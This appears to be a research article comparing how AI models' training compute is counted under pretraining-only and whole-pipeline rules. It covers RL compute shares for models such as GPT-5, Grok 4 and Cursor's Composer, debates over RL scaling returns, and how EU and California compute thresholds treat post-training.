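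OpenAI also did not say how Astra's compute was split between pretraining and RL. Axios reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. If those models graded rollouts, their compute could be substantial, but the whole-pipeline rule would exclude it because they are separate helper models.

### Whether o3 and GPT-5 share GPT-4o's base model

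Epoch AI treats GPT-5's pretraining as unknown in its estimate for the model. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) say that OpenAI used GPT-4o's base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models came from post-training alone.

The claim fits the compute estimates. The median of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5's pretraining is close to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4o, and well inside the range of 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ from its spending study. This is weak support, because many other base models would also fit a range that wide.

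In April 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the coming GPT-5.5 "a new base" and "a new pre-train" (quoted in Thompson's *GPT 6*, 2026). This offers some further support, since he would have had less reason to say so if each earlier GPT-5 model had also had a new base. He didn't identify the old base in that remark.

OpenAI does not disclose which base model each of its models was built on, but AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives a best guess. It lists three recent base models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 two days before o3, so o3 could have been built on GPT-4.1. Even if models share a base, OpenAI may have given the later ones extra rounds of midtraining. Kourabi and Patel report that the company feeds data from its RL programmes back into midtraining, and an estimator could count the extra compute as either pretraining or post-training.

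If Kourabi and Patel are right, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 all have the same compute under the pretraining-only rule. A chart using this rule would show no growth across these four models between May 2024 and August 2025. The whole-pipeline rule would separate them, but only by their post-training compute, the part outsiders know least about.

### Five models under both rules

The table gives a central estimate for each model in units of 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range in brackets. The o3 estimate assumes that the model was built on GPT-4o's base model and that its RL compute was 10 to 30 percent of pretraining compute. For GPT-5, the lower end of the pretraining range is based on the minimum of 30 trillion tokens, and the upper end is the same as GPT-4o's.

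| Model | Pretraining only | r | Whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 37 (30–46) | 20–100% | 50 (36–93) |
| Grok 3 | 37 (30–46) | 2–10% | 39 (31–51) |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 (10–40) | 1% | 20 (10–40) |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 (1.8–5.0) | 10–200% | 5.0 (2.0–15) |
| o3 | 3.8 (1.0–5.0) | 10–30% | 4.5 (1.1–6.5) |

The low end of each whole-pipeline range combines the lowest pretraining figure with the lowest r, and the high end combines the highest of each, so the true values are unlikely to lie near either end. The GPT-4.5 row is based on the hardware evidence instead of Epoch AI's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which was imputed from test scores and is probably too low.

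By the central estimates, Grok 3 and Grok 4 tie for first under the pretraining-only rule, followed by GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5. Under the whole-pipeline rule, Grok 4 moves ahead of Grok 3, GPT-5 moves ahead of o3, and GPT-4.5 stays third.

### How much RL would change the order

A smaller model's total compute is its pretraining compute times (1 + r), so the break-even r, at which it equals a larger model's total, is that larger total divided by the smaller model's pretraining compute, minus one. The table applies this formula to both figures for GPT-4.5 and to the low estimate for Grok 3, ignoring the small amount of post-training in those two models.

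| Pretraining compute of the smaller model | GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4.5 at 2 × 10²⁶ | Grok 3 at 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, at 3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| o3, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 | 4.3 | 6.9 |

If GPT-5 also has GPT-4o's base, the o3 row applies to it as well.

If GPT-4.5 is assigned the database's imputed figure of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the counting rule could reverse its order with GPT-5. To match GPT-4.5, GPT-5 would need an r of 1.1, which is in the upper part of Epoch AI's range but well within it. If GPT-5 was built on GPT-4o's base, it would need only 0.7, almost exactly the ratio that Epoch AI's medians imply, and the two models would be tied. A reader who relies on the imputed figure therefore can't tell which model used more compute in total, although GPT-4.5 is clearly ahead on pretraining.

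The hardware-based figure makes a reversal much harder, because it would require an r of 5.7, nearly three times the top of Epoch AI's range. That would mean 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP of RL, which would take 100,000 H100s 199 days at 10 percent utilisation. GPT-5 came out only 161 days after GPT-4.5, though RL could have started before GPT-4.5's release. At $2 per GPU-hour, the RL would have cost just under $1 billion, about a tenth of OpenAI's projected research compute spending for the year, so OpenAI could perhaps have afforded it. But Epoch AI argued that OpenAI lacked the tasks and experimental results to scale RL that far, and an r above 5 would contradict that argument.

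GPT-5 could still rank above GPT-4.5 if several estimates were wrong at once. With an r of 2, it would need 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining to match GPT-4.5's estimated 2 × 10²⁶ in total, or about 110 trillion tokens at 100 billion active parameters. If GPT-4.5 used 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of the hardware evidence, 67 trillion tokens would be enough. GPT-4.5 is very likely ahead under both rules, as Epoch AI concluded, but that conclusion depends more on how much compute GPT-4.5 used than on how anyone counts GPT-5's RL.

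The same conclusion is firmer for o3. If o3 has GPT-4o's base, its estimated r of 10 to 30 percent is below even the 70 percent it would need against the imputed figure.

Grok 3 and Grok 4 both used more compute than o3 and GPT-5 under either rule. GPT-5's RL compute would have to be nine times its pretraining compute to match the low estimate for Grok 3, and 14 times to match Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No evidence about GPT-5 suggests a ratio close to either figure.

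The order of Grok 3 and Grok 4 is also more certain than their overlapping ranges suggest. The two had equal pretraining compute, so an error in that estimate shifts both totals together, and they differ only in RL, where Grok 4 used ten times as much. Grok 4's total is 1.8 times Grok 3's if its RL used as many FLOP as its pretraining, and about 1.2 to 1.3 times if the two stages used equal GPU-time. Grok 4 therefore ranks ahead in every case under the whole-pipeline rule, while the two models tie under the pretraining-only rule.

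A shared base would also help rank o3 and GPT-5. The two would tie on pretraining, and GPT-5 would rank higher on the whole pipeline if OpenAI gave it more RL. It probably did, since Kourabi and Patel attribute the gains between o1 and the GPT-5 series to post-training and more RL. If the bases differ, the order is uncertain under both rules. With the central pretraining figures, GPT-5 would need an r between 0.4 and 0.65 to match o3's total, and Epoch AI's medians put it barely above that. A 10 percent error in either model's pretraining compute could reverse the result.

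GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are hard to rank under either rule because GPT-4.5's range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP overlaps with Grok 3's. Post-training adds about 1 percent to GPT-4.5 and at most 10 percent to Grok 3, so the choice of rule hardly matters. Grok 3 probably used more compute, and better information about GPT-4.5's cluster would help settle the ranking more than changing the rule would. The rule matters more when comparing GPT-4.5 with Grok 4, because counting the RL raises Grok 4's lowest estimate to 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the top of GPT-4.5's range.

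Under the definition of a frontier model as one of the ten largest at release, GPT-5 would qualify only if its RL compute is counted. In Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, with Grok 4 added, 12 models have figures above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-5 would rank 13th by its pretraining compute. Only five have figures above 5 × 10²⁵, so by its total compute GPT-5 would tie for sixth with Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Ultra. The ranking is approximate because the list has no figures for several large models, including o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also compares a GPT-5 total that includes RL with figures for other models, most of which don't list RL separately.

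## Late 2025 to 2026: models with large post-training shares, and what that compute buys

Since GPT-5's release, a few developers have published post-training shares for their models, and some of these models used more compute in post-training than in pretraining. The developers rarely specify the unit, and they divide training into stages differently.

### Cursor's Composer models

The largest shares come from Cursor, which makes AI programming software. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, published in February 2026, reports that the company scaled up RL 20-fold from Composer 1, using the same pretrained model. Post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining, so the post-training ratio, r, was above 100 percent. If RL made up nearly all of the post-training, Composer 1's ratio was at least 5 percent. An increase in r from 5 to 100 percent would have multiplied whole-pipeline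 compute by only 1.9.

A month later Cursor released Composer 2, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. According to eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. The remaining three quarters is three times that share, so r is about 300 percent.

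Those three quarters cover continued pretraining on mostly code, a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and then RL, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). If half of Cursor's compute went into continued pretraining, counting that half as pretraining lowers r from 300 to 60 percent. Under Epoch AI's written test, the continued pretraining would count as fine-tuning.

Composer 2.5 has the same base as Composer 2. Cursor's *Composer* page puts the share of compute in "additional training and RL" at 85 percent, or an r of about 570 percent, so Cursor itself used nearly twice as much compute on Composer 2.5 as on Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* shows that the model also went through continued pretraining.

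None of these statements includes a unit. For the two models built on Kimi, FLOP seems more likely than GPU-hours, because Cursor can calculate Moonshot's FLOP from parameter and token counts but would need Moonshot's records to know the hours. If the 85 percent refers to GPU-hours on similar chips, and all of it was RL at a fifth to a third of pretraining's utilisation, r in FLOP is only 110 to 190 percent.

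Composer 2.5 could fall above or below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for Epoch AI's list of large models, depending on whether post-training compute is counted. Its base model, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters. If the 85 percent refers to FLOP and the base model was pretrained on between 8 and 52 trillion tokens, then pretraining alone is below the threshold and the whole pipeline is above it.

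An outsider estimating this compute from hardware could easily miss much of it. Cursor's RL system kept training and rollout generation on separate clusters, and Fireworks AI ran the generation on clusters in the United States and Europe. An estimate based on the training cluster alone would leave out the compute used to generate rollouts.

### DeepSeek-V3.2 and other models

DeepSeek reported a much smaller share for V3.2, released in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost" and argues that open models had fallen behind closed ones partly because their developers invested too little in post-training.

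For the original V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining and 5,000 for post-training, a ratio of 0.2 percent. Ten percent of the same pretraining would be 266,000 GPU-hours, 53 times as much post-training, and would cost about $530,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. If "cost" refers to GPU-hours or dollars, r in FLOP could be as low as 2 to 3 percent, because RL has lower utilisation than pretraining.

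It is also unclear which models the 10 percent covers. DeepSeek first used RL to train specialist models in six domains, including mathematics, programming and agentic search, and others for writing and general questions. It then trained V3.2 on their outputs and ran RL on V3.2 itself. The whole-pipeline rule excludes the specialists' compute because they are separate helper models. If the 10 percent were split equally among eight specialists and V3.2, V3.2's own post-training would be about 1 percent of pretraining.

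DeepSeek also continued pretraining V3.2 on 946 billion tokens to adapt it to a form of attention that needs less compute. That is 6.4 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens used for V3. DeepSeek describes this stage separately from post-training, so the 10 percent probably excludes it. If so, a database entry that added only 10 percent to V3's pretraining would leave out a stage more than half that size.

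The table also includes Reflection's Beam model.

| Model | Post-training relative to pretraining | Unit | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% | "Cost" | Post-training, possibly with specialist models |
| Composer 1.5 | Over 100% | Not specified | Post-training, mainly RL |
| Beam | At least 170% | GPU-hours | Main RL stage |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Not specified | Continued pretraining, fine-tuning and RL |
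| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Not specified | Continued pretraining and RL |

Less is known about the closed frontier models. OpenAI did not quantify either stage in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Cursor announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, using ten times more total compute. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) reported the July release of the partnership's first model. If Grok 4.5 is the larger model and the tenfold increase is relative to Composer 2.5, the range of token counts above implies 1 to 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which could be more or less than Grok 4's total. This calculation does not separate pretraining from RL.

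### Ord's estimate of what RL compute buys

A whole-pipeline total counts an operation in RL the same as one in pretraining. In November 2025, Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that RL compute improves models much more slowly than other uses of compute.

Ord started from two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, against compute on a logarithmic scale. One graph shows RL compute, and the other shows inference compute, which a model uses while answering. Increasing inference compute about a hundredfold raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

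The RL line is about half as steep, so the same improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more RL, which is a rounded figure. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000 times more RL. On OpenAI's later chart for o3, scores rose from 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase, so the same gain would take about 7,000 times more.

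Ord also compared models and found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same scores, which fits the rule if o3 had ten times as much RL. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5, and Ord took this to fit another tenfold increase in RL. OpenAI never published GPT-5's RL compute, so the second comparison can't test the rule, but it can be used to estimate that compute. If o3's r was 10 to 30 percent and the two models share a base model, GPT-5's r would be 100 to 300 percent. The lower half of that range falls within Epoch AI's estimate of 10 to 200 percent.

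Ord used inference as a link to compare RL with pretraining. Two earlier studies had estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute gives about the same improvement as 100 times more training compute, which is roughly the increase between successive GPT generations. If RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, one generation's improvement takes a million times more RL compute. Ord called this an educated guess, and it depends on older results, at least one of which came from board games rather than language models.

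Ord argued that scaling RL had been worthwhile even with such poor returns, because RL started with so little compute that large increases added little to the total. But once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

### Epoch AI's reply

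Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes the 10,000-fold figure. It argues that a few points on OpenAI's charts are too few to support a general rule, especially since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis. Ord had partly solved the problem of the missing numbers by finding a version of the o1 graphs with relative compute marked. The lack of data is harder to fix because both charts come from one company and use one kind of mathematics test.

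Epoch AI also objects that better algorithms can change the slope. It points to an experiment in which one RL method improved more than twice as steeply as another, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. It also suspects that OpenAI made little effort to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a tiny part of the budget.

Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the slope would reduce the 10,000-fold increase to a 100-fold one, and RL would give the same returns as inference. The million-fold increase needed to match a GPT generation would become a thousandfold one.

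Cursor's results show that the slope can be unstable. With 20 times as much RL, Composer 1.5 scored 7.9 points higher than Composer 1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Composer 2.5 gained 7.6 points over Composer 2 with less than twice as much training by Cursor. Compute alone doesn't explain the second gain, because Cursor also introduced new training methods and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks.

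Another difficulty with an exchange rate between RL and inference is that the benefit of extra inference can depend on RL. Ord found in earlier work that the first reasoning models improved mostly by reasoning for longer, about 30 times longer in one of Anthropic's models, and that RL made the extra length useful. A base model given 100 times more tokens would not necessarily match a model with 10,000 times more RL, because it may not be able to use them effectively. Epoch AI similarly notes that RL lets models do some tasks that they could not have done before with any amount of inference compute.

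Epoch AI also expects the extra cost of long answers to fall quickly. Scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, so the cost fell roughly threefold in those eight months. Falling costs make inference a cheaper substitute for training over time, but they do not change how much each operation of RL contributes.

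### Experiments on RL scaling

The experiment that Epoch AI cited comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on RL, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. They tested each model on 1,000 problems held out from the training set and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

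R is the share of attempts that succeed after RL compute C. R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, and M is the compute at which the score has made half of its possible gain. The exponent B determines how quickly the score approaches A.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

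Training methods had different performance ceilings, so the same amount of compute could produce quite different results. In one comparison, computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its final score. Other choices, such as how to average the training signal over rollouts, mostly affected how quickly the model improved.

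These curves are far steeper than OpenAI's. With the full method, B was about 2, so going from 20 to 80 percent of the possible gain took four times as much compute. A single S-curve through Ord's figures, with scores running from 0 to 100 percent, would take 10,000 times as much compute to go from 20 to 80 percent, which gives a B of only 0.3.

The difference probably arises because Khatri and colleagues kept the model and problems fixed within each run, while a company developing a frontier model can keep adding harder problems and allowing longer answers. Each change could raise the performance ceiling and start a new period of improvement. OpenAI's nearly straight line might then combine many short S-curves. If so, its slope depends on both compute and how quickly OpenAI found new problems and methods, so it is a poor guide to the results another developer would get.

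It is also uncertain whether a ceiling matters in practice. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fit its data almost perfectly, and the paper argues that most RL runs stop long before the plateau. In mathematics, predictions were very reliable up to twice the compute used for fitting, but they were less reliable in coding and planning. Developers who increase RL compute tenfold or more go well beyond the tested range.

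### How much a model can learn per operation

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Ord bases his second argument on an estimate of how much information a model can learn from each token. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a model can learn at most that much from each token at the start of pretraining. A trained model can already predict most of this information, which leaves about 3 bits per token to learn.

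In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model gets at most one bit of information from each rollout. With 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pretraining. If an agent writes a million tokens before receiving its score, it gets about 3 million times less per token. The gap is a third larger per FLOP, because RL takes 8N FLOP per token and pretraining takes 6N.

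A score carries at most one bit, a maximum reached only when the model succeeds half the time, because a more predictable result teaches the model less. At a success rate of 90 percent, a score carries 0.47 bits, and at 99 percent it carries 0.08.

These are upper limits on what the model could learn, and Ord cautions against reading too much into them. Much of the information in web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a careless comment, whereas success at a task is nearly always relevant. Developers can also provide more than one bit per attempt. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on rollouts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. When the model made a particular mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, the training software inserted a hint there, then trained the model to act as it would have with the hint. This gives the model detailed feedback on one step instead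 of a single score for the whole attempt.

The information argument also does not explain the shallow slope on OpenAI's charts. If RL always took 30,000 times more compute per bit, its line on a logarithmic chart would move to the right but stay just as steep. The slope changes only if RL yields less information per unit of compute as training goes on, which longer rollouts could cause. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times more compute gives only ten times as many scores. That would halve the slope, but in Ord's comparison RL's slope is only a third as steep as pretraining's.

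Ord suggests that RL succeeds despite this because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about almost everything. Composer 2's results fit this idea. Cursor used about three times the base model's compute to train it on coding, and its score on Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' work, rose from 36.0 to 61.3 percent. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public programming test, the score rose from 65.1 to 73.7 percent in Cursor's testing setup. Moonshot had reported 73.0 percent for the same base model in a different setup, which would reduce the gain to 0.7 points. Both benchmarks test programming, so these results don't show how the training affected the model's other abilities.

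### Adding the two stages

The sum of pretraining and post-training FLOP is a sensible measure of the resources used to produce a model, because both stages do the same kind of arithmetic on the same kind of chip. Estimating the cost requires converting each stage's FLOP separately, because utilisation and prices differ. Number formats can differ too. In Composer 2's RL, much of the forward pass used 4-bit numbers and the backward pass used 8-bit ones.

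RL can use hardware that a FLOP total omits, even if the total includes every rollout. Cursor, for example, ran its coding tasks on ordinary processors, in clusters that could each hold hundreds of thousands of virtual machines.

Predicting capability from the sum requires an assumption about how much each stage contributes. Ord's estimates imply that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute improves capability as much as a thousandfold increase in RL compute. Epoch AI, by contrast, judged in its September 2025 analysis of GPT-5 that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute.

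A simple model treats capability as a × log(pretraining compute) + b × log(RL compute). Ord's figures imply that a is three times b, while Epoch AI's judgement implies that b is at least as large as a. For a fixed total, capability is highest when r, the ratio of RL to pretraining compute, equals b/a. That is 33 percent with Ord's figures and 100 percent with equal weights. The table shows how much more total compute a model needs at other ratios to reach the same capability as the best split.

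| Post-training ratio | Total compute needed, Ord's figures | Total compute needed, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8× | 5.1× |
| 33% | 1.0× | 1.2× |
| 100% | 1.1× | 1.0× |
| 570% | 2.5× | 1.4× |

With equal weights, a model with an r of 1 percent needs five times as much total compute as one with an r of 100 percent to reach the same capability. The pretraining-only figure would be misleading in the other direction, since it excludes RL compute.

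The model is certainly too simple, because the value of RL depends on the pretraining before it. Cursor tested this by giving three copies of a smaller open Qwen model different amounts of continued pretraining on code, then the same fine-tuning and RL. The copies that predicted code better after fine-tuning also earned higher scores in RL. Khatri and colleagues found something similar with a larger mixture-of-experts model, which outperformed their 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. A total that adds the stages can't represent this, because it counts an operation of RL the same on any base model.

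Better methods can make up for a large gap in combined pretraining and post-training compute. DeepSeek reports that V3.2 performs about as well as GPT-5 on several reasoning benchmarks. V3.2's training compute comes to about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting V3's pretraining, V3.2's continued pretraining and a 10 percent post-training budget. That is roughly a thirteenth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Some of the gap may come from error in the GPT-5 estimate, and the two models may not be equally capable on other tasks.

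The best ratio also depends on what the developer has to pay for. RL takes three to five times as much GPU time per operation as pretraining, so a developer that buys GPU-hours for both stages should choose a lower r, about 7 to 11 percent with Ord's figures or 20 to 33 percent with equal weights. Cursor did not pay for Kimi K2.5's pretraining and could spend its whole training budget on improving the finished base model, so an r of 570 percent can be sensible for Cursor even if it would be wasteful for a developer starting from scratch.

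## 2025 to 2026: definitions and database fields that cover the whole pipeline

Governments now use training compute to decide which AI models need closer oversight, so whether post-training compute counts has become a legal question. The European Union and California both count it. Epoch AI's database has a separate field for post-training compute, but in March 2026 only one model had a value in that field.

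### Industry and legal definitions

The 2024 *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommended principles for measuring training compute. It referred to "total training compute" but did not specify whether this included post-training. It excluded "discarded versions or branches" of a model and accepted any approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent. Its examples were minor parts of the network's arithmetic, such as layer normalisation. By the same standard, a developer could have ignored post-training for InstructGPT, where it added 1.8 percent, but not for Grok 4.

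The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model poses this risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission (2025) explained how to count this compute in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Developers should generally include "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The Act lists pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. In May 2026, the Commission's website still offered the original guidelines from July 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers who break the rules in August 2026.

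The Commission also counts the compute used to generate data that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. In reinforcement learning (RL), a developer that discards nine in ten rollouts would have to count 26N FLOP for each token it trains on, instead of 8N.

Developers may leave out the compute used for evaluations, exploratory research and generating synthetic data that anyone can download. They may also leave out the compute used to train reward models, which score rollouts, and teacher models, whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. The general rule seems to include the compute for running reward models, since only their training is exempt. Running a reward model half the size of the model being trained would add about one-eighth to the RL total.

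The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30 percent. A pretraining-only figure for o3 would probably fall within this margin if RL used 10 to 30 percent as much compute as pretraining. But OpenAI knows how much compute it used for RL, so it would still have to include that compute.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations for a "frontier model". According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The law does not mention synthetic data or reward models.

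Its explicit reference to RL avoids a dispute over an earlier American rule, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. That order, no longer in force, also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with staff from Google DeepMind, describes the order as counting pretraining and post-training compute together. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, considered it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos's reading is closer to the text, which referred only to the computing power used to train a model.

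| Compute used for | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | SB 53 | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and RL | Not specified | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Generating synthetic data | Not specified | Counted unless the data are public | Not specified | Not counted |
| Training reward models and teachers | Not specified | Not counted | Not specified | Not counted |
| Experiments and discarded versions | Not counted | Not counted | Not specified | Not counted |

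Generating synthetic data can take more compute than RL. Epoch AI estimated that generating text for Microsoft's Phi-4 took about 25 percent as much compute as pretraining the model, which it called a relatively extreme case. The RL that Microsoft later used to turn Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus took less than 0.01 percent. If the synthetic text was private, the EU rule would raise Phi-4's total by about a quarter, while Epoch AI's rule would leave it unchanged.

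The EU has a separate test for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute. Cursor's Composer 2.5 is far above this threshold, with a post-training ratio (r) of about 570 percent. Even if Cursor's figures refer to GPU-hours, the ratio in FLOP is probably at least 110 percent. Cursor would therefore count as a provider if Composer 2.5 qualifies as a general-purpose model.

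### The proposal to count fine-tuning above 15 percent

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that the United States count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. They wanted this cut-off to separate ordinary adjustments from retraining that gives a model new general capabilities. Counting all fine-tuning seemed impractical to them. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of pretraining compute.

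They did not run a fine-tuning experiment to find this cut-off. Instead, they calculated it from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which measured how a model's loss, its error in predicting text, falls as pretraining compute rises. They took the random variation in loss to be about 1 percent, so a fall of 2 percent would be a statistically significant improvement. They also assumed that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The compute needed for a 2 percent fall is then:

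0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

This is an increase of 14.4 percent, which Pistillo and Villalobos rounded up to 15 to avoid false positives.

The calculation seems to misapply the Chinchilla formula. Its exponent applies only to the part of the loss above a fixed minimum of about 1.69, which training cannot remove. The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for the Chinchilla model. A 2 percent fall in the total loss is therefore a 16 percent fall in the part that training can reduce, and it takes about three times the compute, not 14 percent more.

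A more basic problem is that the formula describes pretraining, whereas RL can make a model much better at difficult tasks with little compute, whether or not the model gets better at predicting text. Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1 on its long-reasoning setting. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77 percent, although o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Some of the gain came from longer answers, and OpenAI has not confirmed that the two models share a base. Still, a 15 percent cut-off would probably have excluded the training that made o1 a reasoning model. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledged exceptions and cited a method that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of its pretraining compute.

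Their worked example also appears to contain an error. They wrote that a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would reach the American threshold of 10²⁶ once fine-tuning was counted. For that to happen, fine-tuning would have to use 5.7 times as much compute as the original training, which is about the ratio Cursor reports for Composer 2.5.

The 15 percent cut-off is easier to defend as a rule for rounding. Ignoring post-training up to that level understates a model's total by at most 13 percent, which is small compared with the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for a "Confident" entry. But the rule would create an odd jump at the cut-off. A model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining would count as 9 × 10²⁵ if post-training added 15 percent, but as 1.04 × 10²⁶ if it added 16 percent.

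Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) chose a similar cut-off for this kind of reason in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They would let developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together use less than 20 percent of total compute, or an r of 25 percent if those operations make up all of the post-training. For 23 models, they compared estimates based on hardware with estimates based on parameters and data, and found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggested that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which would typically differ from either one by about 18 percent. The Commission did not adopt this suggestion and lets developers choose either method.

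### Verification and evasion

Pretraining compute is easier for outsiders to check. They can calculate it from the parameter and token counts, then compare the result with the number of chips and the length of the run. A regulator can also compare the declared compute with the model's performance. Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models in which more training compute generally went with lower loss. They found the relationship between compute and capabilities more complex after pretraining, because a good post-training method can improve particular skills with little compute.

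Developers also know their pretraining compute earlier than their RL compute. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer typically knows one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that its model will exceed a threshold. RL compute is harder to predict, because a developer can extend RL training if scores are still rising or resume it after release. It is also harder to audit from outside. Cursor, for example, generated its rollouts on clusters run by another company.

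These differences could affect California's definition. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definition of a frontier model. According to AGORA's copy of the law, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. All three criteria favour a pretraining-only rule, although the current definition also counts RL compute.

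The main argument for counting the whole pipeline is that developers could otherwise avoid a threshold by moving compute out of pretraining. For example, a model that uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 5 × 10²⁵ for RL is below a 10²⁶ threshold if only pretraining counts, but its whole-pipeline total is 1.4 × 10²⁶. Developers could also relabel midtraining, since no law settles whether it belongs to pretraining or post-training, but relabelling would not change a total that includes both.

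A similar problem arises with limits on how well a model can predict text. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had proposed such limits, using perplexity as the measure. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure would push developers towards more RL.

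The whole-pipeline rule has its own loophole because it leaves out helper models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe a developer that trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model below the threshold. They estimate that such methods can cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about tenfold. The Commission's guidelines would count the compute used to generate private training data with the large model, but not the compute used to train the large model itself.

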